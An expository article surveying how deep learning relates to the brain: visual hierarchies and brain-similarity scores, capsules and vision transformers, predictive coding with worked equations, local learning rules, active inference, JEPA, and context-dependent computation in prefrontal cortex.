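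In principle, almost all real tasks are compositional. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that any function a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, breaks down into a manageable number of steps with a few inputs each. This makes the theorem widely relevant but weakens it as an argument for copying the brain's particular hierarchy, because many other deep designs could also benefit. A network that can represent a function may also still be unable to learn it. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no efficient method can learn every small logic circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that local filters, which narrow the search, and training on intermediate steps both make learning easier.

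### Do better networks predict the brain better?

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared many networks with recordings from monkeys. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the responses of IT neurons better. The top layer of the best network accounted for about half of the predictable variation in IT, although the network hadn't been trained on neural data. The *STSBench* paper, which presents a dataset of monkey recordings, describes later findings that early layers predict V1 and deeper layers predict V4 and IT.

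To calculate a brain-similarity score, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. They use most of the images to fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of one network layer. Then they test the formula on the rest and usually adjust the result for noise in the recordings. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, has applied this method to many networks.

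For several years, networks that were better at recognition also predicted brain responses better, but this relationship later reversed. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that IT scores rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then fell as accuracy improved further. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on more detailed recordings and found the same trade-off. Those recordings came from only two monkeys, each shown 14 images, but the result is more convincing because it agrees with the larger Brain-Score datasets.

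More controlled experiments suggest a plateau instead of a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, whereas the 135 had come from many different developers. If C is training computation in units of 10^13 operations, they found that

neural score ≈ 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

behavioural score ≈ 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

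where the behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. By these formulas, increasing training from 10^19 to 10^22 operations would raise the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.46, but the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60. A network can apparently come to make the same mistakes as a primate without its units becoming much more like neurons.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found the same plateau in eight datasets, including human brain scans, so it is not limited to monkeys or electrode recordings. Using more brain data to fit the linear formula raised the scores most, even though this doesn't change the network.

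*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) offers some contrary evidence. Larger networks matched human brain scans reliably better than smaller ones, but about 50 times as many weights raised the average correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107. More interestingly, the first layers best predicted the brain's earliest responses to an image and the last layers its latest, with a correlation of 0.96 between layer and timing. These networks were vision transformers, in which every layer can draw on the whole image, so a brain-like order of processing can emerge even when units don't cover larger patches of the image in later layers, as they do in a convolutional network.

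Training seems to cause much of the mismatch. Linsley and colleagues retrained six networks, both convolutional and transformer-based, to rely on the parts of each image that people considered important in an online game. All six then predicted IT responses better than any of the other networks tested in 2023.

High scores have become weak evidence that a network works like a brain. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), very different networks scored practically the same, and with linear prediction the best ones predicted a person's brain responses as well as or better than another person's brain did. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), trained networks sometimes scored no better than networks with random weights, although the two kinds captured different aspects of the brain's response. A small drop in score is therefore also poor evidence that a network has stopped working like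 a brain.

### How hierarchical is the visual cortex?

AlexNet's layers form a single sequence, and signals pass through it in only one direction when the network labels an image. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen showed that the macaque's visual system is much more complicated. They compiled published studies of the wiring between 32 areas and arranged the areas on ten cortical levels. They judged which of two areas was higher mainly by where fibres end within the thickness of the cortex. Fibres going up the hierarchy mostly end in a middle layer, which fibres coming down mostly avoid. Felleman and Van Essen counted 305 connections, nearly a third of all possible ones.

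The data fit more than one order. In 1996, Claus Hilgetag and colleagues searched by computer for arrangements that broke as few of the rules as possible and found more than 150,000 equally good ones. But many of these had broadly similar sequences, so the direction from V1 towards IT is much less doubtful than the exact number of levels.

Mice have a weaker visual hierarchy than monkeys. In 2022 Rinaldo D'Souza and colleagues traced the connections of ten mouse visual areas and found overlapping levels and several non-hierarchical circuits. Mice can still hunt crickets by sight, so useful vision evidently doesn't need a steep hierarchy. But mouse vision is far blurrier than a monkey's, and recognising fine detail may need more levels.

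Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru raised a broader objection in 2023 with their "shallow brain" hypothesis. As *Imagination vs. routines* explains, even the primary sensory areas send signals directly to structures beneath the cortex, such as the thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem. Areas at all levels also receive signals from below the cortex. The brain therefore has many short loops working in parallel, as well as the long route through successive cortical areas. On this hypothesis, the short loops carry out much of the brain's fast thought and movement.

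The anatomy behind the hypothesis is well established, but *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* acknowledges that nobody has yet proved by experiment or computation that the short loops have this role. Under the hypothesis, the deep route would work alongside the short loops. If the hypothesis is right, convolutional networks reproduce a real part of the visual system but omit much of what makes it work, including connections between cortical columns that don't follow the hierarchy.

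### Capsules, GLOM and vision transformers

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, has long criticised pooling because it discards exact positions. A network may detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth but miss that the mouth is above the eyes. Hinton's alternative was the capsule, a small group of units whose combined output gives both the probability that a part is present and its pose (details such as position, angle and size). Each capsule for a part predicts the pose of the whole. If the nose and mouth capsules predict the same pose for the face, the face capsule becomes active. The network repeats this step a few times, strengthening the links from parts to the whole for which their predictions agree.

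Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton tested the idea in 2017. After training on ordinary handwritten digits, their capsule network recognised 79% of digits that had been slightly stretched, rotated or moved, compared with 66% for a convolutional network with a similar number of weights. On CIFAR-10, however, its error was 10.6% even when they combined seven networks, and good convolutional networks already did much better. Capsules tended to waste capacity on modelling the cluttered backgrounds in photographs, and the repeated agreement step made the networks slow.

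In 2021 Hinton proposed GLOM, a different way to represent parts and wholes. GLOM gives every patch of the image a stack of about five vectors, which represent levels from small parts up to the whole scene. It repeatedly updates each vector based on the levels above and below it, its own previous value, and similar vectors at the same level in other patches. Patches that settle on nearly the same object-level vector belong to one object. Hinton presented GLOM as an idea and not a working system. Others have since built small versions, but neither GLOM nor capsules became a standard design for vision.

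The vision transformer, the design that did catch on, has less visual structure built in. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2020. It cuts a 224×224 image into 196 square patches and treats them much like words in a sentence. Attention can connect any two patches from the first layer onwards. The vision transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but outperformed the best of them when trained on 300 million images.

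This result suggests that convolution is mainly useful as an inductive bias, an assumption about the task built into a network before training. The assumption is that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer can learn these regularities from enough examples. Brain-similarity scores follow a similar pattern. Gokce and colleagues found that CORnet-S, a convolutional network with brain-inspired recurrent loops, scored well after very little training. Vision transformers started far behind, but with more training they caught up and could overtake it.

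The brain's way of building up an image is therefore not necessary for strong machine vision when data are plentiful. Vision transformers still have many layers, so they are not evidence against hierarchies of abstraction in general. Built-in structure could also be valuable if AGI has to learn new skills from as few examples as people do, as ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires.

### Visual errors in current models

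Today's leading models did worst on vision in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues traced 31% of the 18 models' wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. More than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element. The models repeatedly had trouble with objects that were partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. An AI model sorted the errors into these categories, but a second model chose the same category 84% of the time. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

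These errors look a little like the ones Hinton worried about, since many concern where things are and which parts belong to which object. But the models rarely lack a visual skill altogether. A model that fails one of the four variants of a question is only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group of four variants about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 failures.

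The errors are also becoming rarer. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a 73.9% chance of answering a whole group of visual questions correctly four times over. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 90.2%. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two designs to show what made the difference, but such rapid progress is a reason to be careful about blaming the remaining errors on the models' lack of some feature of the brain.

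The typical human rater took about a minute over a visual question, long enough to count the mugs one by one and check again, an advantage that the exam's scores don't show. The monkeys in the 2023 recordings saw each image for a fifth of a second, which is closer to the quick recognition that convolutional networks were built to imitate. Looking again at a chosen part of a scene probably relies on top-down feedback. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, so the models couldn't crop or enlarge an image, which may partly explain why longer reasoning helped them so little with vision.

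## Feedback, prediction and local learning

Convolutional networks leave out the fibres that run back down the visual hierarchy. Neuroscientists have proposed several jobs for this feedback. It could strengthen the response to whatever an animal is attending to, help lower areas interpret an ambiguous edge, carry predictions of what those areas are about to receive, or help them learn. It could easily do all four. Silencing a higher visual area usually changes how strongly V1 cells respond but doesn't silence them, so feedback seems mostly to adjust activity that input from the eyes has already started.

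Predictive coding is a theory of prediction and learning. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 version, each level predicts the activity of the level below. Feedback carries the prediction down, and only the error, the part the prediction missed, travels up. Their model explained why some cells in V1 respond well to a short bar but weakly to a long one. In natural scenes, short edges are usually pieces of longer ones, so a model trained on such scenes predicts the long bar well and has little error to send up. When Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback, the model's cells kept responding to long bars.

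The theory needs value neurons, which hold each level's current estimate, and error neurons, which signal the difference between that estimate and the prediction from the level above. *Predictive coding networks for temporal prediction* (Millidge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a circuit in which value neurons in one layer inhibit error neurons in the layer below. But most long-range feedback fibres in the cortex excite their targets, so a real brain would have to subtract the prediction through local inhibitory cells. Some neurons in the mouse visual cortex fire when the scene stops moving while the mouse keeps running, as error neurons should. This is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that the whole cortex works this way.

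### One step of predictive coding

In predictive coding as a theory of the cortex, predictions flow down from the top level to generate the image. Engineers who use predictive coding to label images usually reverse this, so that predictions go from the image towards the label and errors come back from the label. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls the original arrangement the generative mode and the reversed one the discriminative mode. Most of the accuracy figures for predictive coding therefore come from networks in the discriminative mode, rather than the one proposed for the cortex.

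Number the layers from 0 (the image) to L (the label). Let x_l be the activity of layer l, W_l the weights leading into it, and f the non-linear function. The error at layer l is

ε_l = x_l − W_l f(x_(l−1))

and the "energy", a term borrowed from physics, is half the sum of all the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ_l ‖ε_l‖²

During training, the software fixes the first layer to the image and the last to the right label. The layers in between then adjust their activity in small steps that lower the energy:

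Δx_l = γ[−ε_l + f′(x_l) ∘ W_(l+1)ᵀ ε_(l+1)]

Here γ is the step size, f′ is the slope of f, and ∘ means multiplying element by element. The first term pulls a layer towards the value predicted for it, and the second pulls it towards values that would better predict the next layer. Once the activities settle, the weights change:

ΔW_l = α ε_l f(x_(l−1))ᵀ

where α is the learning rate. This is a local learning rule, meaning one that changes a connection using only signals available at that connection. Each weight changes by the error at one end multiplied by the activity at the other. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) give these equations in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*.

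The smallest possible example is a chain of three units with no non-linear step. The input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 0.5, so the hidden unit's activity is 2 and the output is 1. The target output is 2, so the software fixes the output at that value and lets the hidden unit settle, here with γ = 0.5.

| Stage | Hidden activity | Hidden error | Output error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
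| After one step | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.414 |
| After two steps | 2.344 | 0.344 | 0.828 | 0.402 |
| Settled | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With α = 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.04 and the second by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.192. The network's output for the same input rises from 1 to 1.41. Backpropagation would have raised the weights by 0.05 and 0.2, for an output of 1.44.

The rule is local, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of copied weights. The activity update contains W_(l+1)ᵀ, so errors have to return through connections exactly as strong as the ones that carried the predictions. Rosenbaum (2022), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, notes that backpropagation could also use local updates if feedback connections passed its derivatives back, and that it would need the same matching connection strengths. A brain using predictive coding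 might be able to keep the strengths matched, because the forward and return connections join the same two neurons and the same rule can change both by the same amount.

### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

*An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) showed that this kind of network approximates backpropagation using only local changes. The match is closest when the output is pulled only weakly towards the right answer. Suppose that, instead of fixing the output at 2, the software pulls it towards 2 with a force of strength β = 0.01 and divides the resulting weight changes by β. Before they are multiplied by α, the changes are 0.494 and 1.980, compared with 0.5 and 2 for backpropagation and 0.4 and 1.92 when the output was fixed.

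This weak pull comes from equilibrium propagation, a method that Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017 for any system that settles into a state of balance. The system settles once freely and once with a nudge towards the right answer, and the difference between the two states shows how to change each weight. If C is the cost of the wrong answer and F = E + βC, then

gradient of C ≈ (1/β) × [∂F/∂W when nudged − ∂F/∂W when free]

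For a layered predictive coding network the last term is zero, because all the errors vanish when the network settles freely.

Predictive coding can also match backpropagation exactly under stricter conditions. Yuhang Song and colleagues showed in 2020 that it does so if the network starts from an ordinary forward pass, γ is 1, and each layer's weights change at the moment the error first reaches that layer. In the three-unit chain, the second weight changes immediately, by 1 × 2 = 2. One step later the hidden error is 0.5, and the first weight changes by 0.5. Beren Millidge and colleagues extended the match to networks with almost any wiring, provided the predictions stay frozen while the errors settle. It is hard to see how a brain would meet the conditions for either method, because Song's requires a precise timing signal for every layer and Millidge's requires a way to hold predictions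 still.

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, found a more natural condition, that the network is much wider than it is deep. In a linear network, the settled energy equals the ordinary error divided by a number s that depends on the weights. In the three-unit chain, s = 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so the settled energy is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, as in the table. If the weights are scaled suitably, s approaches 1 as the network gets wider, and the gap between the two methods shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. The proof covers only linear networks. Experiments with convolutional networks and small transformers agreed with it, but they ran for only 100 training steps, and the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 steps to settle.

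Innocenti and colleagues suggest that the brain meets this condition, with 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and six layers of cortex. The comparison is loose because those six layers lie within each cortical area and are different from the levels that run from V1 to IT.

A close match between local learning and backpropagation makes it more plausible that brains do something like backpropagation. But an exact match would not improve accuracy for an engineer who already has backpropagation. Any gain would have to come from cases where the two methods differ, or from better hardware.

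Song and colleagues illustrate one such difference with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day the bear injures its ear and can't hear the water. Backpropagation corrects the error by weakening the shared connections from the sight of the river, which also weakens the expectation of salmon. In predictive coding, the shared activity falls first. This creates a new error for the smell, and the connections to smell strengthen to compensate. Song and colleagues found that predictive coding reduced interference when networks learned one example at a time or moved between tasks. This advantage may not hold in large networks. According to Innocenti and colleagues, the only setting in which predictive coding has clearly learned in fewer updates than backpropagation becomes unstable as networks grow wider and deeper.

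### Other local learning rules

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found a simple way to avoid copying the weights. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections. During training, the forward weights gradually come to roughly align with the random ones, so the errors start to change the forward weights in useful directions. Etter describes a compromise called sign symmetry, in which each backward connection copies only the sign of the forward one. Sign symmetry has come close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet, which suggests that a brain wouldn't need exact copies. Target propagation instead gives each layer a target activity, computed with an approximate inverse of the layers above.

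Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) has no backward pass. The network processes a real example and then a fake one, such as a digit paired with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to make its total squared activity high for real examples and low for fake ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Hinton reached about 1.4% error, which is typical of simple networks trained by backpropagation. The method has done less well on harder tasks. *The Price of Locality* (2026) tries to explain why it does worse than backpropagation, and *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) concludes that artificial test data made it look better than it is.

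In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several kinds of target propagation on ImageNet, using networks without shared filters to stay closer to biology. The correct label was missing from the top five guesses about 49% of the time with backpropagation, 83% with feedback alignment and 95% with the best version of target propagation. All of these methods had done reasonably well on MNIST, so results on small tests were a poor guide to results on large ones.

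### Predictive coding in deeper networks

Predictive coding, which Bartunov and colleagues didn't test, also has trouble with scale. Pinchetti and colleagues compared six versions of it with backpropagation on a common set of tasks. Predictive coding did as well as backpropagation with five layers, but it got worse with more layers, whereas backpropagation generally got better. Training also took about three times as long as backpropagation for a five-layer network and seven times as long for a seven-layer network on a larger dataset.

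Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, traced the failure to the settling process. Each time the error signal moves back one layer, the software multiplies it by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the first signal to arrive eight layers down has shrunk by a factor of 100 million, leaving it too small to change a 32-bit number near 1. The early layers may therefore learn very little. A larger step size lets the signal through, but Pinchetti and colleagues had found that it reduced accuracy.

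Goemaere and colleagues addressed this by adjusting the errors directly and computing how each one affects the final output. This finds the same settled state, over 100 times faster in a 20-layer test network, and almost closes the gap with backpropagation. But the settling is no longer local, because it uses the same backward pass through the whole network that predictive coding was meant to avoid. Only the weight changes are still local. In their experiments, the settings that worked best also made predictive coding behave most like backpropagation.

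Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, kept the settling local and trained the first predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet. They nudged the output both towards and away from the right label and compared the two results, which cancels much of the approximation error.

| Task and network | Predictive coding, accuracy | Backpropagation, accuracy | Source |
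|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 89.5% | 89.4% | Pinchetti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 87.2% | 90.0% | Pinchetti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (18 layers with shortcuts) | 70.4% | 93.2% | Pinchetti and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, non-local settling | 92.2% | 92.4% | Goemaere and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 10 layers, five guesses | 86.8% | 87.8% | Kerjan and colleagues |

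The ImageNet result is better than AlexNet's in 2012 and far better than anything Bartunov and colleagues got from local rules. Training took 18 days on one graphics chip, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation, although Kerjan and colleagues think better software would narrow the gap. Their network also used convolution, so it did not meet a biological restriction that Bartunov and colleagues had imposed.

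Other researchers have tried to train deeper networks. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) rescaled each layer according to the network's width and depth to train 128-layer networks. These reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) also trained 128-layer networks on these two tasks, by connecting the output error directly to selected hidden layers. Both methods solve a real stability problem, but the tasks are too easy to show any benefit from the depth. Pinchetti and colleagues had already scored slightly higher with three hidden layers.

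The newest approach stacks fewer layers. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) connected the last hidden layer of a shallow network to the first, so that letting the network settle for longer has the effect of adding layers. The loop has at most four layers, so errors never travel far. With about 1.5 million weights, the network reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, above the best earlier predictive coding result with the much larger ResNet-18. Similar loops also solved hard Sudoku puzzles, and using repeated refinement in this way has become popular well beyond predictive coding.

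Salvatori and Forasassi also trained a small language model whose loop was a single transformer block. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 111, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 111 equally likely tokens. The same design trained with standard derivatives scored 113. This is the best evidence so far that predictive coding can handle language, but the model was tiny, with 8.7 million weights, and was trained on only 48 million tokens. Each training step on the Wikipedia text also needed 400 rounds of an inner calculation to find the nudged state.

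Most advocates of predictive coding now expect any saving to come from hardware in which the settling happens physically. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) makes the theoretical case for such a device. Goemaere and colleagues write that no such hardware exists yet, and Kerjan and colleagues think it is unclear whether predictive coding would run efficiently on it.

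### Could backpropagation be better than the brain's method?

Hinton spent decades looking for a way that brains might learn like deep networks, but in 2023 he began to suggest that backpropagation might be the better method. He argued that a large language model had perhaps a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the model knew far more facts than any one person. Backpropagation therefore seemed to pack more knowledge into each connection.

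People, however, learn from much less data. A person might hear or read a few hundred million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on trillions. Both observations can be true because the two systems face opposite shortages. A brain has a huge number of connections but little experience, so it would benefit from a method that learns quickly from each example, whereas a language model has more text than it can easily store, so it benefits from a method that compresses well. Hinton's comparison is a good reason not to assume that the brain's rule would improve today's models, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that has to learn a new job in a few hours.

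### Active inference and AXIOM

Active inference extends prediction from perception to action. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed it, proposes that a living thing acts to keep its observations close to the ones it expects, such as a normal body temperature. The quantity it lowers is the free energy,

F = average over q of [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where o is what the agent observes, s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is the agent's current belief about that state, and p(o, s) is its model of how states and observations go together. If all the uncertainties are bell-shaped with a fixed width and the agent keeps only its single best guess, this reduces to the predictive coding energy plus a constant.

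The agent chooses an action by estimating the free energy it expects afterwards, which is lower for actions that should lead to preferred observations or reduce uncertainty. Suppose that a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and that a card nearby says which. Reading the card wins nothing, but it removes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so the agent has a reason to read it first. An ordinary reward-seeking planner would also read the card if it looked two moves ahead, so this built-in curiosity, which supporters regard as a major advantage, helps most when planning far ahead takes too much computation.

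In 2025 VERSES, a company where Friston was chief scientist, released a game-playing system called AXIOM. It divides each frame into objects, sorts them into types, and learns how each type moves and what happens when objects meet. It learns by Bayesian updates after every frame, without backpropagation. When something doesn't fit its model, AXIOM adds a new component, and it periodically merges components that do the same job. This makes it a counterexample to Dehghani and Levin's complaint that Bayesian systems are limited to the hypotheses they start with.

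VERSES tested AXIOM on ten simple arcade-style games, allowing 10,000 moves of practice in each. AXIOM matched or beat DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind system that uses deep learning to model its environment, with about a million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. But VERSES designed the games itself, and their plain backgrounds and single-coloured objects suit a system that already assumes the world consists of separate objects moving in simple ways. The comparison shows how much a good inductive bias can help, but it is much weaker evidence that active inference was responsible for AXIOM's results.

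The company put AXIOM's code online for academic use. Later in 2025, its researchers described a related system for a simulated household robot. The robot completed about two thirds of its tidying tasks, compared with a little over half for the best earlier method. The tidying tasks are a harder test than the games, although the robot also relied on hand-built skills.

AXIOM's only link to the brain is the general principle of lowering free energy. Its object types and motion patterns are statistical tables, and nothing in it corresponds to neurons or cortical areas. The principle is also hard to test on animals, because almost any behaviour can count as lowering free energy if suitable preferences are assumed.

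### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

Yann LeCun's alternative to language models also relies on prediction, but it avoids predicting raw data. A model that tries to predict every pixel of a video of a windy street has to guess the position of every leaf, which is impossible and rarely useful. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of what comes next instead. One network, the encoder E, turns the current input x into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, uses this list and a planned action a to predict the list for the next input y. Training reduces the distance

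‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖

where E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

The slow copy, E′, is meant to prevent a trivial solution in which the encoder gives the same list for every input. The prediction would then always be perfect, but the model would have learned nothing. Updating E′ gradually, and not training it directly on the error, usually avoids this. Other versions add a penalty when the lists become too alike.

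In 2022 LeCun proposed stacking these models into a hierarchical JEPA. The lower level would predict fine detail a moment ahead, and the higher level a more abstract summary over a longer period. To plan a trip, the higher level might choose "get to the airport", and the lower level would work out how to reach the street and find a taxi. Like the soup recipe, this system would combine hierarchies of abstraction, timescale and control, so it is one of the clearest engineering proposals for the kind of organisation that Dehghani and Levin recommend.

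The results so far come mostly from single-level versions. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that the robot could then move objects it had never seen before. It succeeded in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video. But the researchers had to do the job that LeCun intends for the higher level, by giving the robot pictures of the intermediate steps, first the object in its grip and then the object near its destination.

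LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion to pursue this approach. The case for it depends partly on whether predicting raw data fails to teach a model how the world works. Transformer reports mixed evidence on this question. A small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board. Another model learned to give nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets.

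JEPA is less like the brain than its reputation suggests. LeCun compares some of his planned modules to brain structures, and predicting at an abstract level fits what many neuroscientists believe about the cortex. But V-JEPA 2 is a transformer that learns by backpropagation, and it has no error neurons, settling or local learning rule. It shares the goal of prediction with the brain, but so do ordinary language models, and V-JEPA 2 differs from those models mainly in what it predicts.

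## Context that changes what a circuit computes

In predictive coding, feedback depends on what an animal expects to see. Animals also need to process the same scene differently when their goal changes. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) studied this in two macaques. The monkeys watched a patch of moving red and green dots and then looked towards one of two targets. The shape and colour of a mark on the screen signalled whether to judge the dots by motion or by colour. If the motion pointed to one target and the colour to the other, the right answer depended on the mark. Both monkeys learned to follow the relevant feature and largely ignore the other.

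### Why adding the cue isn't enough

A single artificial unit can't do this task if it merely adds the cue to its other inputs. Let m be +1 if the motion favours target 1 and −1 if it favours target 2, and let k be the same for colour. The cue c is 0 for motion and 1 for colour. The unit chooses target 1 if

am + bk + gc > θ

where a, b and g are its weights and θ is its threshold. In stimulus A, motion favours target 1 and colour favours target 2. In stimulus B, it is the other way round. To choose correctly, the unit must satisfy four inequalities:

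- A with the motion cue: a − b > θ
- A with the colour cue: a − b + g ≤ θ
- B with the motion cue: −a + b ≤ θ
- B with the colour cue: −a + b + g > θ

The two lines for A require g to be negative, because switching the cue to colour has to lower the total, but the two lines for B require g to be positive, so no set of weights works. The cue adds the same amount for any pattern of dots, so it can bias the unit towards one target but can't change which feature matters.

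Multiplication solves the problem. The unit can choose target 1 if

(1 − c)m + ck > 0

which leaves only m under the motion cue and only k under the colour cue.

The proof applies only to a single threshold unit, and a network with two hidden units can do the task. The motion unit computes max(0, m − 2c), the colour unit computes max(0, k − 2(1 − c)), and the output unit chooses target 1 if their sum is more than 0.5. Under the colour cue, the motion unit receives at most −1, so it stays at zero whatever the motion. A cue added before a non-linear step can therefore act as a gate.

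A system needs some interaction of this kind if it must reverse its response to the same input when its goal changes. Context dependence is therefore a strong candidate for a necessary feature of general intelligence. But the requirement is easy to meet, since an ordinary network with one hidden layer can learn such an interaction.

### How the prefrontal cortex selects what matters

Mante and colleagues recorded from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps with planning and following rules, and found that irrelevant signals arrived there only slightly weakened. They had expected the brain to solve the task by filtering out the irrelevant feature earlier, in the visual areas. Strong irrelevant motion even produced a bigger motion signal than moderate relevant motion, but barely affected the monkey's choice. In one monkey, the colour signals were too unclear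 to show whether irrelevant colour was filtered out early.

They then used backpropagation to train a recurrent network on a similar task, with the cue as an ordinary added input. The trained network's activity resembled the recordings in most respects. A simplified version of the network uses only two numbers. One tracks the developing choice. The other decays to zero after each burst of evidence, pushing the choice up or down as it decays, and the cue determines the direction.

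| Burst of evidence for target 1 | State just after the burst | Settled state, motion cue | Settled state, colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Both kinds of evidence enter the circuit at full strength under either cue, but only the relevant kind has a lasting effect on the choice.

This may not be how monkeys do it. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted simpler models directly to the same recordings. Models in which the cue changed how activity settled fitted no better than models in which it subtly changed the incoming signals. A model in which the cue could change only the starting state did much worse. So the cue probably does more than set a starting point, but we can't tell from the recordings where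 it acts.

An animal with many tasks could also save effort by reusing parts of one task in another. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three overlapping tasks. In one, the monkeys judged an object's shape and looked along one diagonal of the screen. In the other two, they judged its colour, looking along the same diagonal in one task and the other diagonal in the other.

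The researchers looked for shared subspaces, which are sets of activity patterns that carry the same kind of information in more than one task. A classifier trained to read colour from the lateral prefrontal cortex in one colour task could also read it in the other, although the eye movements differed. Eye-movement signals were also shared between the two tasks that used the same diagonal.

The monkeys had to work out which task was in force. After one switch from shape to colour, the colour classifier's accuracy rose from 64% to 69% over about 70 trials, while a shape classifier's fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. These changes are small, but they tracked a separate neural measure of which task the monkey thought it was doing. The representation of the irrelevant feature weakened more clearly here than in the 2013 experiment, so the brain may well have several ways to select information.

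Other studies suggest that sharing isn't universal. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* found that human brain scans fitted separate patterns for different task contexts. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found a shared memory subspace in the medial prefrontal cortex, but not when the animals heard the sounds passively. An animal can use shared patterns to apply what it learned in one task to another, while separate patterns keep tasks from interfering.

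### Dendrites and neuromodulators

Pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex, have a shape that suits gating. Their dendrites are the branches that receive signals. Those near the cell body receive much of the input that drives the cell, while a long apical dendrite reaches towards the surface of the cortex, where many feedback fibres end.

In 1999 Matthew Larkum and colleagues studied these cells in slices of rat cortex. Input to the far end of the apical dendrite had little effect on its own. But when it arrived within a few milliseconds of a spike at the cell body, it set off a long calcium pulse in the dendrite, and the cell fired a burst of spikes instead of one. Feedback can thus amplify a response that other input has already started. In 2016 Naoya Takahashi, Larkum and colleagues found that weakening these calcium pulses made mice worse at detecting faint touches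 to a whisker, so the mechanism seems to affect perception.

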